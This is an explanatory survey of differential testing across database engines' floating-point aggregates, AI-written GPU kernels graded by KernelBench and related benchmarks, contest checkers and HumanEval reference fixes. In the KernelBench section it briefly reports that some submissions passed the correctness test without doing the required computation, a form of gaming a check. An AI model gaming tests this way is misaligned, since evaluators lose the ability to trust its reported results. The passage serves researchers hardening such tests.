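An anomaly may be a bug in the engine or a mistake in the tester's assumptions, so someone has to investigate it. A faulty engine may still give a bounded answer if the fault's effect is smaller than the rounding error the bound allows. As κ grows, larger faults can go undetected. At a bound of 0.5, an answer that is wrong by 40% counts as bounded.

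The formula also shows when a fixed tolerance is too loose or too strict. With 10,000 rows, a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹ equals the bound only when κ is about 900, and DuckDB's 1% only when κ is about 9 billion. At a lower κ, the tolerance accepts errors that rounding can't cause, and at a higher κ it may reject correct engines. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru examined sums in TPC-H, a standard set of business data and queries for testing databases, and found a κ of about 1. The tolerances in use were between 15 and 150 million times too loose for these sums, so false passes are the greater danger for ordinary sums. With random test generators, false failures are the greater danger. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru copied a generator that often picks the largest positive and negative numbers, up to about a fifth of the columns were indeterminate.

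### A variance that comes out negative

The choice of algorithm matters too. The variance of a column is the average squared distance from its mean. An engine can calculate it in one pass by adding up the values and their squares, then using

variance = (sum of squares − (sum)²/*n*) / *n*.

Suppose a table records four events as Unix timestamps (seconds since the start of 1970). The values are 1,000,000,004, 1,000,000,007, 1,000,000,013 and 1,000,000,016. Their mean is 1,000,000,010 and their differences from it are −6, −3, 3 and 6. The squares of these differences add up to 90, so the population variance is 90/4 = 22.5.

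The one-pass formula has to find that 90 as the difference between two 19-digit numbers, and doubles of this size are 512 apart.

| Quantity | Exact value | Value in double precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 4,000,000,080,000,000,490 | 4,000,000,080,000,000,000 |
| (Sum)²/4 | 4,000,000,080,000,000,400 | 4,000,000,080,000,000,512 |
| Difference | 90 | −512 |
| Variance | 22.5 | −128 |

Each of the two large numbers is correct to about 16 digits, but subtracting them cancels all of those digits and leaves only the rounding errors. The computed variance can therefore be negative, which is impossible for a true variance.

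Welford's method also reads each value once, but it never forms the two huge numbers. It keeps a running mean *m* and a running total *M* of squared distances from the mean. For the *k*th value *x*, it calculates *d* = *x* − *m*, adds *d*/*k* to the mean, and then adds *d* × (*x* − new mean) to *M*. The table leaves out the billion common to every value and mean.

| Value | *d* | New mean | *M* |
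|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 13 | 7.5 | 8 | 42 |
| 16 | 8 | 10 | 90 |

Dividing 90 by 4 gives 22.5. Double precision can store every number in this calculation exactly, even with the billion included.

The condition number of the variance, κ_V, is the square root of the sum of squares divided by the sum of squared distances from the mean. When the mean is large, this is roughly the mean divided by the standard deviation, which for the four timestamps is about 210 million. It is the same for both algorithms, but the one-pass formula's error can grow with the square of κ_V, whereas Welford's grows at most in proportion to it. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru write both cases as

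relative error ≤ *C*κ^*p*,

where *C* is close to γₙ, and *p* is 2 for the one-pass formula and 1 for Welford's method. For the timestamps, the bound is about 20 for the first and about 0.00000009 for the second. The one-pass answer is wrong by a factor of 6.7, so rounding explains it.

Setting the bound to 1 gives the *testability boundary*,

κ* = (1/*C*)^(1/*p*).

With 10,000 rows, the boundary is about 900 billion for Welford's method and for ordinary sums, but about 950,000 for the one-pass formula. Adding rows increases *C*, which lowers the boundary.

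Beyond this point, a comparison that uses only the algorithm's error bound cannot reject an answer of 0 or one that is twice the true value, and many bugs would produce errors no larger than that. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru argue that no oracle can then tell a bug from rounding, which is slightly too strong. With a bound of 20, rounding could not explain an answer that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, and a tester who knew every step of the engine's calculation could repeat it and compare the results bit by bit.

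### What happened on eight engines

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru raised κ_V from 1 to a billion and measured how quickly each engine's errors grew to find out which algorithm it used. They tried eight engines but got usable measurements of the built-in variance function from only six. SQLite has no such function, so they added one that uses Welford's method. They excluded MonetDB because it returned 1,388 of 4,000 stored values with a changed last digit, which made the exact reference useless.

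Of the remaining six, only ClickHouse behaved like the one-pass formula, with a measured *p* of 2.05. PostgreSQL, MySQL, DuckDB, DataFusion and QuestDB all had values of 1.06 or less.

The columns in TPC-H cause no problems for either algorithm, with a κ_V of at most 13.4. But many databases store values, such as timestamps, that are far from zero and close together. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru built columns of 10,000 rows for six common ways of storing data.

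| Stored data | κ_V | Relative error of ClickHouse's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps in seconds, within one minute | 98 million | 2,100% |
| Map coordinates in metres, about 1 m apart | 1.7 million | 2% |
| Timestamps in nanoseconds, within one hour | 1.6 million | 1% |
| Temperatures near 300 K in thousandths of a kelvin | 1.0 million | 0.8% |
| Prices near 500,000 that barely move | 990,000 | 0.5% |
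| Daily share prices near 100 | 6.8 | Within a bound far below 1 |

The first five columns lie beyond the one-pass boundary, although ClickHouse's error was 2% or less on four of them. DuckDB's relative error on those five was at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A tester who compared the two engines with a tight tolerance would report a bug in ClickHouse, but DuckDB's 1% rule would accept at least the errors of 0.5% and 0.8%.

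Other aggregates in ClickHouse had the same weakness. On a column with a κ_V of about 100 million, the standard deviation came out as 0 instead of 0.991. The slope of a regression line was −3.6 instead of +0.6.

ClickHouse's developers describe its default function, *varPop*, as numerically unstable and offer *varPopStable*, which is slower but more accurate. In the tests, *varPopStable* had a relative error of about 10⁻⁸ on a column where *varPop* was wrong by 100%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru therefore treat the default as a design choice and never classify its errors as anomalies.

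That is fair to ClickHouse, whose documentation confirms that the developers chose the unstable method. But researchers who infer an engine's algorithm from its errors, and then judge the errors by that algorithm, could excuse a bug in an engine whose developers meant to implement Welford's method.

Finally, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru ran 360 randomised tests of sums, averages and variances on six engines and found no anomalies. They varied the table size and the kind of data, including columns with heavy cancellation and columns of nearly equal values. They left out two kinds of data for which the error bound does not hold: numbers too close to zero for full precision and numbers so large that their squares overflow. The result suggests that the oracle rarely reports an error in a correct engine. The tests provide little evidence of how many bugs the oracle would catch, because they found none.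 Deliberately planting faults in an engine would help to measure that.

### Engines that round in the same way

Suppose the candidate and the reference both use the one-pass formula and add the four timestamps in the same order. Both return a variance of −128, so even a comparator with no tolerance accepts the answer. A third engine that used Welford's method would return 22.5 and lose a majority vote. A check for negative variances would catch this case but miss ClickHouse's standard deviation of 0, because 0 is a possible value.

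Engines sometimes round identically. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru made DuckDB, PostgreSQL and MySQL add the rows in sequence, all three returned the same sums down to the last bit, even where κ was huge. Comparing these three therefore can't reveal the digits that they all lose to rounding. A bug in only one engine would still produce a difference, though, so Mandarapu and Kunkunuru go too far in concluding that the comparison has no power against a summation bug.

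Giving the reference more digits helps, but not always enough. Kulkarni and Panchekha (2025), in *Mixing Condition Numbers and Oracles for Accurate Floating-point Debugging*, discuss tools that repeat a calculation with pairs of doubles, which roughly doubles the precision. For √(*x* + 1) − √*x* with a very large *x*, the two roots can be too close for even this precision to separate them. The program and the reference then return the same wrong answer. On 546 difficult calculations, such a reference detected 65.4% of the errors, while Kulkarni and Panchekha's tool, which uses condition numbers instead of comparing two results, detected 96.1%. Their tool also raised fewer false alarms, and 80.0% of its warnings were correct, compared with 56.5% for the reference.

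Arithmetic with exact fractions avoids the problem because it never rounds, however large the condition number is. It would be too slow for everyday queries but is fast enough for testing. A standard deviation needs a square root, which usually isn't a fraction, so the program has to calculate the exact variance first and then as many digits of the root as the comparison requires.

Müller and colleagues describe a number format for database engines that makes sums independent of the order of addition. Used directly, it made grouped sums 4 to 12 times slower, but after tuning it added only 2.7% to the time for whole queries in MonetDB. The format makes one engine's results repeatable, but two engines would match each other only if both adopted it.

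Exact arithmetic removes only rounding errors. SQL has two variance functions, one that divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by *n* and another that divides it by *n* − 1. If the author of the exact program and the developers of the engine confuse them in the same way, both programs return 30 instead of 22.5 for the four timestamps.

### When a rounding error changes a decision

Tolerances and error bounds apply to numbers, so they can't reconcile two outputs that contain different rows, which can happen when a query filters on a floating-point result. For example, if ten rows each contain 0.1 and a query returns the group only if its sum is at least 1, an engine that adds the rows one by one gets 0.9999999999999999 and returns nothing. An engine that adds the rows in pairs, and then adds the pairs, gets exactly 1 and returns the group. The sums differ by about one part in 10^16,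 but one output is empty and the other has one row.

The bug report *TPCH query 15 returns non-deterministic result*, for the database engine Apache Drill, probably describes a case where floating-point rounding changed a query's result. The query calculates each supplier's revenue and returns the suppliers whose revenue equals the highest. PostgreSQL always returned one row, while Drill sometimes returned one and sometimes none. If Drill calculates the revenues twice and adds the sales in a different order the second time, the top supplier's revenue may round differently and not equal the maximum.

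In *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) proved that when versions of a program compare rounded numbers, nobody can guarantee that they reach the same decision. A vote among them can therefore fail even when every version is free of faults.

Comparing fewer digits only moves the borderline, as it did in the 1986 experiment, where it also led to the cosine fault. Rounding the sums first has the same problem, because 0.4999 rounds to 0 and 0.5001 to 1. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on fault-tolerant software, gives the theorem behind this. If a rule applied separately to each number always gave neighbouring whole numbers the same result, then 1 and 2 would have the same result, as would 2 and 3, and so on. Every whole number would then have the same result, and the comparison would be useless.

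With two thresholds, three correct versions can take three different paths and leave the voter without a majority. The disagreement may also last, as in one of the chapter's examples, where one version classifies a sensor as failed and stops using it while the others continue to use it.

Brilliant and colleagues suggested that each version warn the voter when it has compared two very close numbers, and that the voter then ignore that version's result. A database tester can similarly check whether the threshold lies within the error bound of the exact sum. If it does, the tester can accept either decision or discard the test. In the ten-row example, the exact sum of the stored numbers is about 1.00000000000000006 and the bound is about 10⁻¹⁵, so the threshold of 1 lies well within the bound.

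However, the discarded tests are also the ones that would reveal an engine that treats "at least 1" as "more than 1". The tester can find that bug by using a column of whole numbers, which engines add without rounding.

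## GPU kernels: wrong code that matches the reference

A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, divides a calculation among thousands of *threads* that work at the same time. The program those threads run is called a *GPU kernel* (unrelated to the Linux kernel). Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and use. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) roughly estimates that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. But few people can write them, and the work is slow. Engineers took five years to produce FlashAttention, an important kernel for the Transformer models behind chatbots.

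Language models now write many such kernels, and differential testing is the usual way to check them. Each task starts from a short, readable reference program in PyTorch, a Python library for AI. As with database engines, two correct programs may round differently, so the comparator needs a tolerance.

### The correctness test in KernelBench

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) contains 250 tasks of this kind: 100 single operations such as matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete AI models. Each task fixes the input's shape (the number of rows, columns and so on). The grader runs the candidate and the reference on five random inputs of that shape.

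*MultiKernelBench* (2025), a successor that covers several kinds of chip, kept the five inputs and the usual comparator, which works like NumPy's `isclose` with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01.

Ouyang and colleagues chose five inputs after testing 100 generated kernels on both 5 and 100 inputs. Fifty kernels passed every trial, and 19 gave wrong values in every trial. The rest didn't compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed some trials and failed others.

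This suggests that drawing more inputs from the same distribution adds little, but it doesn't show that the fifty kernels were correct. A fault that appears on 1% of inputs has a 95% chance of going undetected in 5 trials and a 37% chance in 100, so the longer test would often catch it, but neither test can catch a fault that these inputs never trigger.

### A sum with half its terms missing

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes such a fault in a kernel written by Sakana AI's system, the AI CUDA Engineer. (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs.) Sakana AI released the system's kernels in 2025 as a "Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

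The task begins with a convolution, which computes weighted sums of neighbouring input values. For each output, the program then takes the smallest of 16 numbers in each of 64 rows and adds up the 64 results. Finally, it applies the GELU function and adds a constant. GELU multiplies *x* by the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, so it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

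The candidate's threads add the row results in stages, halving the number of partial sums each time. A wrong loop condition skips the stage that should reduce 64 partial sums to 32, so the final sum contains only half the terms. The table shows the effect when every row has the same minimum.

| Minimum of each row | Correct sum | Candidate's sum | Correct GELU | Candidate's GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
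| −0.2 | −12.8 | −6.4 | about 0 | about 0 |
| −0.05 | −3.2 | −1.6 | −0.002 | −0.088 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

KernelBench's inputs almost always produce something like the first line. The values after the convolution are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the smallest of 16 is nearly always negative. Even half of the 64 terms usually sum to between −10 and −4, where GELU is flat. The outputs differ by more than the tolerance only if the candidate's sum is above about −2.7.

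Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 sums, and none of the candidate kernel's sums exceeded −3.7. One run of the kernel computes 8,192 sums, so the simulation covered about ten times as many as the five official trials. The largest difference between the two programs' outputs was 0.0005. A tolerance of 0.0001 could have exposed the fault on rare inputs. An input generator that led to positive sums would have exposed it even with the loose tolerance.

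### Checking one output for every input

Biberstein and colleagues used a tool called DIRIGO to find the fault. It compares the two programs at one output position for all possible inputs, whereas an ordinary test compares all the outputs for one input.

The tool first runs both programs and records their operations. It then replaces the input numbers with symbols and works out a formula for the chosen output in each program. The thread's number is also a symbol, so a few formulas can describe the roughly two million threads in the example. If *S*₆₄ is the sum of all the row minima and *S*₃₂ the sum of half of them, DIRIGO has to decide whether

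GELU(*S*₆₄) + *b* = GELU(*S*₃₂) + *b*

for every input. An automatic solver called Z3 either proves the equation or finds an input that breaks it. DIRIGO then runs the original programs on that input and reports a wrong computation only if their outputs differ by well over the tolerance.

This approach is practical because these kernels perform the same steps whatever numbers they receive, and because their faults tend to affect many outputs. DIRIGO found 226 wrong computations, 218 of them at the first output position it checked.

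### Six hundred faulty kernels

Biberstein and colleagues ran DIRIGO on 6,988 of Sakana AI's kernels for the short-sequence tasks. KernelBench's test had marked all of these kernels correct, but DIRIGO found faults in 600 (8.6%). The tool could not handle another 1,872 and ran out of time on 1,175. It found no confirmed fault in the remaining 3,341, and proved 1,646 of those correct at every output position.

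Leaving out the unsupported and timed-out kernels raises the share with faults to 15%. Neither percentage is a reliable error rate for AI-written kernels, because the dataset contains many near-copies. For example, 135 kernels drop, add or reorder an operation, but they all come from three tasks.

The table also shows how many of the faulty kernels triggered a warning from Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer, which checks a kernel for illegal memory access and timing errors as it runs.

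| Fault | Kernels | Flagged by the sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong synchronisation between threads | 220 | 220 |
| Wrong exchange of values within a group of 32 threads | 73 | 14 |
| Access outside an array, or reading uninitialised memory | 81 | 58 |
| Wrong computation | 226 | 3 |
| Total | 600 | 295 |

Random comparison misses synchronisation faults because they depend on timing. Threads often pass numbers to each other through shared memory, and a *barrier* makes them wait until all of them have finished writing. Without one, a thread may read a number too early or overwrite a number that another thread still needs, which is called a *data race*. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a matrix multiplication with a missing barrier. On a particular GPU, the threads may finish reading in time on every run, although Nvidia's rules don't guarantee that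 order. Changing the input numbers would not reveal the fault, but running the code on a different GPU might.

Running the kernel repeatedly can help detect races. *RESOLVE* (2026) describes a tool that compares the whole memory after each run, so it can detect a race even if the final output is within the tolerance. The tool still misses a race if the order of events doesn't change between runs.

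Whether a memory fault changes a kernel's output can depend on what is stored in the memory it touches. A kernel that reads uninitialised memory gets whatever earlier work left there, which may be harmless. The sanitizer flagged only one of the 14 kernels that read uninitialised shared memory. A write outside an array may land in memory that nothing else uses. In the faulty exchanges within groups of 32 threads, a thread may read from a partner that has already stopped. The result is undefined, but it can also be harmless on the GPU used for the test.

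Wrong computations pass when the random inputs never expose the mistake, as in the GELU example. The 226 cases also include wrong constants and wrong memory layouts, where a kernel reads the right array in the wrong order. If later steps average or flatten the numbers, a value from the wrong position may change the output by less than the tolerance. The sanitizer is of little use for these errors, because a kernel can compute the wrong formula without breaking any memory rule.

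For each of the 226 wrong computations, DIRIGO found an input on which the original programs gave different outputs. Like C programs with undefined behaviour, the other 374 kernels break the rules of their language, CUDA, so nobody can rely on their results, but some may never have produced a wrong output on the GPU they were tested on.

DIRIGO misses some faults too. It did not count 221 further differences that it couldn't confirm on the original programs. It also treats floating-point numbers as exact, so it can't find errors caused by rounding or low precision. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reports faults in AI-written kernels that escape both ordinary tests and tools that assume exact arithmetic.

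### Shapes the test never uses

DIRIGO checks each kernel only at the shape the task specifies. Other shapes can expose faults that neither DIRIGO nor KernelBench's random inputs would reveal. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) includes a simple matrix multiplication that starts one thread for each cell of the result, in blocks of 1,024. To get the number of blocks, it divides the number of cells by 1,024 and rounds down.

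KernelBench tests square matrix multiplication only at 4,096 by 4,096, which divides exactly into 16,384 blocks. For a 100 by 100 result, the kernel would start 9 blocks and fill 9,216 of the 10,000 cells, leaving the other 784 without a result.

Whether this is a fault depends on the specification. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shapes fixed because writing a kernel for one known shape is a legitimate way to make it faster. *KernelGenBench* (2026) varies the shape, data type and memory layout, which makes more sense for a kernel meant to replace a general PyTorch function.

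### Tolerances larger than the answer

One KernelBench task applies *softmax*, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025. The original tolerance of 0.01 was about four thousand times as large as that average.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports that KernelBench's newer tolerances are 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and still 0.01 for 16-bit ones. Even 0.0001 is forty times the average softmax output. Martínez and Sorensen found that KernelBench accepted a softmax kernel with a missing barrier, one that skipped half the output positions, and one that stored every value one position too far right.

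A stricter tolerance can also reject correct kernels. Martínez and Sorensen submitted their simple matrix multiplication for a task that multiplies a matrix by a vector. The shape was suitable and the algorithm was correct, but one result differed from the reference by 53.5 because PyTorch adds the products in a different order.

For two of the complete AI models, the reference itself fails the test. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, ran each reference in its normal 32-bit precision and again in 64-bit precision. The results differed by more than the benchmark allows at 352 positions for one model and 9,379 for the other. A candidate more accurate than the reference could therefore fail.

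### How scores changed under stricter tests

Early revisions of KernelBench removed or repaired tasks whose outputs were little help in judging the candidate. METR excluded 45 tasks from its version of the benchmark. One problem was the calculation mean(softmax(*x*)), which always equals 1 divided by the number of values, because softmax outputs add up to 1. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* repaired many such tasks and added an optional mixture of input distributions, though a normal distribution remained the default.

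*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests for the single-operation tasks and had people check them. These tests showed that KernelBench had overestimated the rate of correct kernels by 31% on kernels from the team behind the AI CUDA Engineer. Other researchers changed the tolerance, such as *The FM Agent* (2025), which reduced it from 0.01 to 0.0001 for its own evaluation.

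Some submissions have also passed KernelBench's test without doing the required computation. To make this harder, Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They also set the tolerance for 32-bit numbers to 0.001 and compared speeds with a faster PyTorch setting. Kernels written by GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models they tested, had appeared to run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. Under the new rules, they ran at 0.88 times PyTorch's speed.

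Most of that drop came from the faster PyTorch setting. The stricter correctness test alone reduced the average speedup on single operations from 1.37 to 1.17. With the faster setting in use, the test reduced the average speedup on short sequences only from 0.88 to 0.85.

To measure what such changes catch, Du and colleagues planted faults in correct kernels and kept 7,384 for which they had found a valid input that exposed the fault. KernelBench's five random inputs missed 16.9% of these, and the miss rate varied widely by kind of fault.

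| Planted fault | Missed by KernelBench | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8.7% | Plus changed to minus |
| Indexing | 14.4% | Rows and columns swapped |
| Operation semantics | 14.9% | Ties resolved wrongly |
| Boundary | 22.9% | Last part of an array skipped |
| Synchronisation | 27.8% | Barrier removed |
| Precision | 78.6% | Total kept in 16-bit numbers |

Random inputs easily expose wrong arithmetic, but the official test shapes often divide evenly into blocks, so the code for leftover elements never runs. Precision faults mostly cause errors within the tolerance, so the test misses them too.

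The inputs in this study lay between 0 and 1, a range that hides different mistakes than one centred on zero. Softmax programs normally subtract each row's largest number from every entry in the row before calculating exponentials, because the exponential of a large number may be too big to store. A kernel that skips this step still gives the right answer on inputs between 0 and 1, no matter how many random inputs are drawn from that range.

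In a slightly larger pool that included complete models, the rules in *KernelBench-Verified* caught 8.5 percentage points more of the planted faults than the official test did. Du and colleagues attribute 4.0 points to the new inputs and 4.5 to the tighter tolerance. Multiplying the inputs by a constant can't reveal faults that appear only when the inputs have a different shape.

Drawing inputs from a wider range can make a test worse. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published method that draws numbers of very different sizes, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times because rounding errors grew too large. Two inputs chosen for each task caught 98.0% of the planted faults in single operations and short sequences, compared with 83.1% for the official five inputs. Two chosen inputs still caught 94.8% of faults that had not been used to choose them. These results are useful for ranking the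 tests, but planted faults in fairly simple kernels can't show how often real kernels are wrong.

The share of kernels found to be wrong depends heavily on what counts as correct. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 kernels that a public dataset recorded as successful and found that 39.5% failed checks that involve no numerical tolerance. Most of these failed because they returned an ordinary number where PyTorch returned infinity or "not a number". Without that check, the share fell to 8.7%.

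Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement for a PyTorch program should reproduce this behaviour, because hiding an invalid value can silently corrupt later results. This requirement is reasonable for a general replacement, but a user who knows every input is an ordinary number may not need it.

Some newer systems apply stricter checks while they search for faster kernels. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that tested almost every kernel that set a new speed record on extra shapes and special values. Of those it tested, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed. These were the fastest kernels from one system, so the failure rate is weak evidence about AI-written kernels in general.

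### When the reference has the same fault

In nearly all the cases above, the reference was right and the candidate was wrong. The comparison missed the fault because the generated inputs never triggered it or the comparator allowed the difference. Better inputs, repeated runs or a suitable tolerance could reveal many of these faults, but they could not reveal a mistake that the reference shares.

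KernelBench contains tasks in which the reference is probably not what its author intended. Zhang, Yu and colleagues excluded three whose PyTorch programs always return zero. A candidate that copies such a program matches it exactly on every input. The candidate is technically correct, because the PyTorch program is also the specification. Finding the error requires asking what the program was supposed to calculate.

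The two programs can also share code. In the GELU example, the candidate replaces only the minimum and the sum with its own kernel and calls PyTorch for the other three steps. A fault in PyTorch's convolution would affect both programs, and DIRIGO would not find it, because it leaves out identical operations at the start of the two programs.

Formal proofs have the same limitation. Martínez and Sorensen used AI agents to write kernels for all 100 single-operation tasks and computer-checked proofs that the kernels meet their specifications. Zhang, Nie and colleagues sampled ten kernels from software that runs language models. Their tool, LARK, proved nine equivalent to their PyTorch references under exact arithmetic and found a data race in the tenth. Such a proof covers every valid input of the specified shape, so it doesn't depend on a test-input generator. But if the PyTorch program calculates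 the wrong thing, a kernel proved equivalent to it will have the same error.

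## Programming contests and code benchmarks: checkers and wrong reference solutions

In a programming contest, competitors write programs for short, precisely worded problems, and a judging system runs each program on secret inputs. The expected outputs come from the organisers' program. A contest is therefore a large differential test, with the competitors' programs as candidates and the organisers' program as the reference. Some problems have billions of right answers, and sometimes the organisers' answer is wrong. Many of the problems used to train and test AI coding models come from contests and have the same difficulties.

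### What a jury prepares

Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), the specification for problems on one judging system, requires a statement, at least one secret test, a jury solution that passes and an *input validator*, a program that checks whether an input obeys the rules in the statement. If the statement says that the road map is connected and has at most 1,000 roads, the validator checks both conditions in every test. Without it, a carelessly written test generator might leave one town cut off, and a correct program that assumes a connected map could crash.

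The format can also include deliberately wrong solutions, which the tests should reject, and invalid inputs and outputs, which the jury can use to test its own validators. Many problem authors also write a simple solution that is easy to get right but too slow for large inputs. According to a comment on mazihang2022's blog on Codeforces, a popular contest site, they compare it with the main solution on thousands of small cases, which usually catches most errors.

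The time limit has to keep slow solutions from passing. Under Kattis' default settings, it must be at least twice the running time of the slowest accepted jury solution, and any solution that the jury considers too slow must take at least 1.5 times the limit.

The checker decides whether an output is right. For many problems it only has to compare the output with the jury's, ignoring extra spaces. For decimal answers it allows a tolerance; *AutoCode* (2025) gives the example of 10⁻⁶. But *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several valid outputs, and each of those needs its own checker.

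### Print any shortest path

Suppose a map has five towns and roads 1–2, 2–5, 1–3, 3–5, 1–4 and 4–3. The task is to print any shortest path from town 1 to town 5. Two paths use only two roads, and the jury's program happens to print "1 2 5".

| Competitor's output | Comparing text with "1 2 5" | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 5 | Accept | Accept |
| 1 3 5 | Reject | Accept |
| 1 4 3 5 | Reject | Reject, because it uses three roads |
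| 1 5 | Reject | Reject, because there is no such road |

A text comparison wrongly rejects the second output. Storing every valid answer would work for five towns but not in general. For example, a square grid of streets with 20 blocks on each side has about 138 billion shortest routes between opposite corners.

The checker instead reads the map and follows the competitor's path. It confirms that the path starts in town 1 and ends in town 5, and that a road joins each town on the path to the next. These checks don't require the jury's answer. The checker then counts the roads and compares the total with the length of the shortest path, which it normally takes from the jury's output.

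In a guide to writing checkers, the Codeforces user Zlobober compares a bad checker with a good one for a problem that asks for the heaviest path that visits no town twice. The bad checker examines the competitor's path carefully but only adds up the weights of the jury's, and it marks the competitor wrong if the totals differ. The good checker examines both paths with the same function. It marks the competitor wrong if the jury's path is better and accepts the output if the two are equally good. If the competitor's path is better, it returns a special verdict, "Fail", so that the jury knows to investigate its own solution.

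Suppose the jury's program in the shortest-path example has a fault and prints "1 4 3 5". If a competitor finds the shorter path "1 3 5", the good checker reports that the jury's answer is wrong. A competitor whose program has the same fault gets a false pass, because both paths are valid and equally long. If every competitor makes the jury's mistake, the checker never detects it.

For shortest paths, the checker could compute the correct length itself, but it would then contain another reference solution, which could also be wrong. For the heaviest path, nobody knows a method that is fast on all large maps, so the checker has to rely on the jury's answer.

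Problems that require "a valid arrangement, or NO if there is none" have a similar gap. A checker can verify an arrangement, so if any competitor finds a valid one, the checker can prove that the jury's "NO" is wrong. But if the jury's and competitor's programs both print "NO", the checker has no arrangement to verify and can't tell whether the answer is right.

### When the jury was wrong

The jury and competitors made the same mistake on the Codeforces problem *Fridge Lockers*. Several flatmates each own a fridge and want to lock them with a given number of chains. Each chain joins two fridges and costs the sum of their prices. Either owner can open it, so every fridge needs chains to at least two others. The task is to find the cheapest arrangement.

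MikeMirzayanov, who runs the site, admits that he and almost all the participants came up with the same wrong solution, which was to join the fridges in a ring and put any extra chains between the two cheapest. His counterexample has five fridges with prices 3, 4, 1, 4 and 5, and six chains. The ring uses each fridge twice, which costs 2 × 17 = 34, and the extra chain costs 1 + 3 = 4, for a total of 38. But the six chains can also form two triangles that share the cheapest fridge. That fridge then has four chains and the others have two each, so the total is

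4 × 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 + 4 + 5) = 36.

Comparing the participants' programs with the jury's would have confirmed the wrong answer almost every time. The organisers kept the problem by limiting the number of chains to the number of fridges, which made the ring correct.

Comparing a solution with a slow reference doesn't always reveal its errors. KAN (2017), in *Situation with Round 421 problem div. 1A/div. 2C*, describes a round whose organisers had several testers, a correct brute-force solution and a stress test that compared it with the author's solution. The two programs agreed on every small test, but the author's solution was wrong. The organisers found out only after adding an input from a *hack*, a competitor's attempt to break another competitor's program. Hours later, KAN still knew of no solution that seemed undoubtedly correct, so the round did not count towards anyone's rating. In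 an older case, the organiser Gerald Agapov asked the whole site for help with a problem, and after 24 hours nobody had solved it.

At a regional university contest in November 2025, the jury's solution to one problem was wrong, and the error came to light because the strongest teams failed that problem. *A Few Afterthoughts of ECNA 2025* (2025), written by one of the proctors, describes the problem, which is about an election where the last-placed candidate drops out each round and you decide who gets their votes. You are in second place and want a majority as soon as possible. The jury's solution gave you all the votes of each eliminated candidate. One team asked the judges about an election with 3, 7, 8, 9, 80 and 100 votes, where you have the 80.

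The accepted method collects 3, 7, 8 and 9 votes in turn and needs four rounds to reach 107 out of 207. The team found a way to do it in two. In the first round, two of the three votes go to the candidate with 7 and one goes to the candidate with 8. Three candidates are then tied at 9, so they all drop out together and release 27 votes. The two top teams from MIT kept getting rejected, while other teams passed at the first attempt. The proctor noticed this, guessed what the jury had done and wondered whether a competitor who knew the problem was wrong should submit the wrong solution to get it accepted. The proctor believes the judges re-marked the problem after the contest.

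Checkers have bugs too. In Educational Codeforces Round 73, a faulty checker gave wrong verdicts on one problem. awoo (2019) reports in *Issue of Educational Codeforces Round 73* that neither the author nor the reviewers had noticed the bug, and the code compiled without warnings.

Some problems replace the checker with an *interactor*, a program that exchanges messages with the competitor's program while it runs. According to ICPC's *2024 JudgingNotes* (2024), the rules for a major university contest, the interactor may choose later input based on the program's earlier output to expose an error. In a round organised by sevlll777, a buggy interactor accepted incorrect programs, but an analysis found that it had not rejected any correct ones. Competitors have little reason to report false passes.

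Contest organizers find many wrong reference solutions because hundreds of people attempt the same problem, and some protest when they think their rejected programs are correct. Benchmark maintainers get no such protests from the AI models they test, so a wrong reference solution stays in the benchmark unless somebody reads the rejected programs.

### EvalPlus and the references in HumanEval

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, was for years the standard test of AI-written code. It has 164 short Python problems, each with a reference solution and a few tests. It is easy for today's models, but it was one of the first benchmarks whose reference solutions other researchers checked thoroughly.

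They did so in a 2023 project called EvalPlus, whose methods are summarised in *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026). A language model first wrote some inputs for each problem. A program then produced many more by *type-aware mutation*, which changes a value but keeps its type. For example, it might turn the list 3, 5, 8 into 3, 5, 5, 8 or 3, −5, but never into text. The expected output for each new input came from the reference, so the references had to be right. The EvalPlus team found 18 defects in them, affecting 11% of the problems, and used corrected references for the enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+. The largest drop in the models' pass rates on the new tests ranged from 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had.

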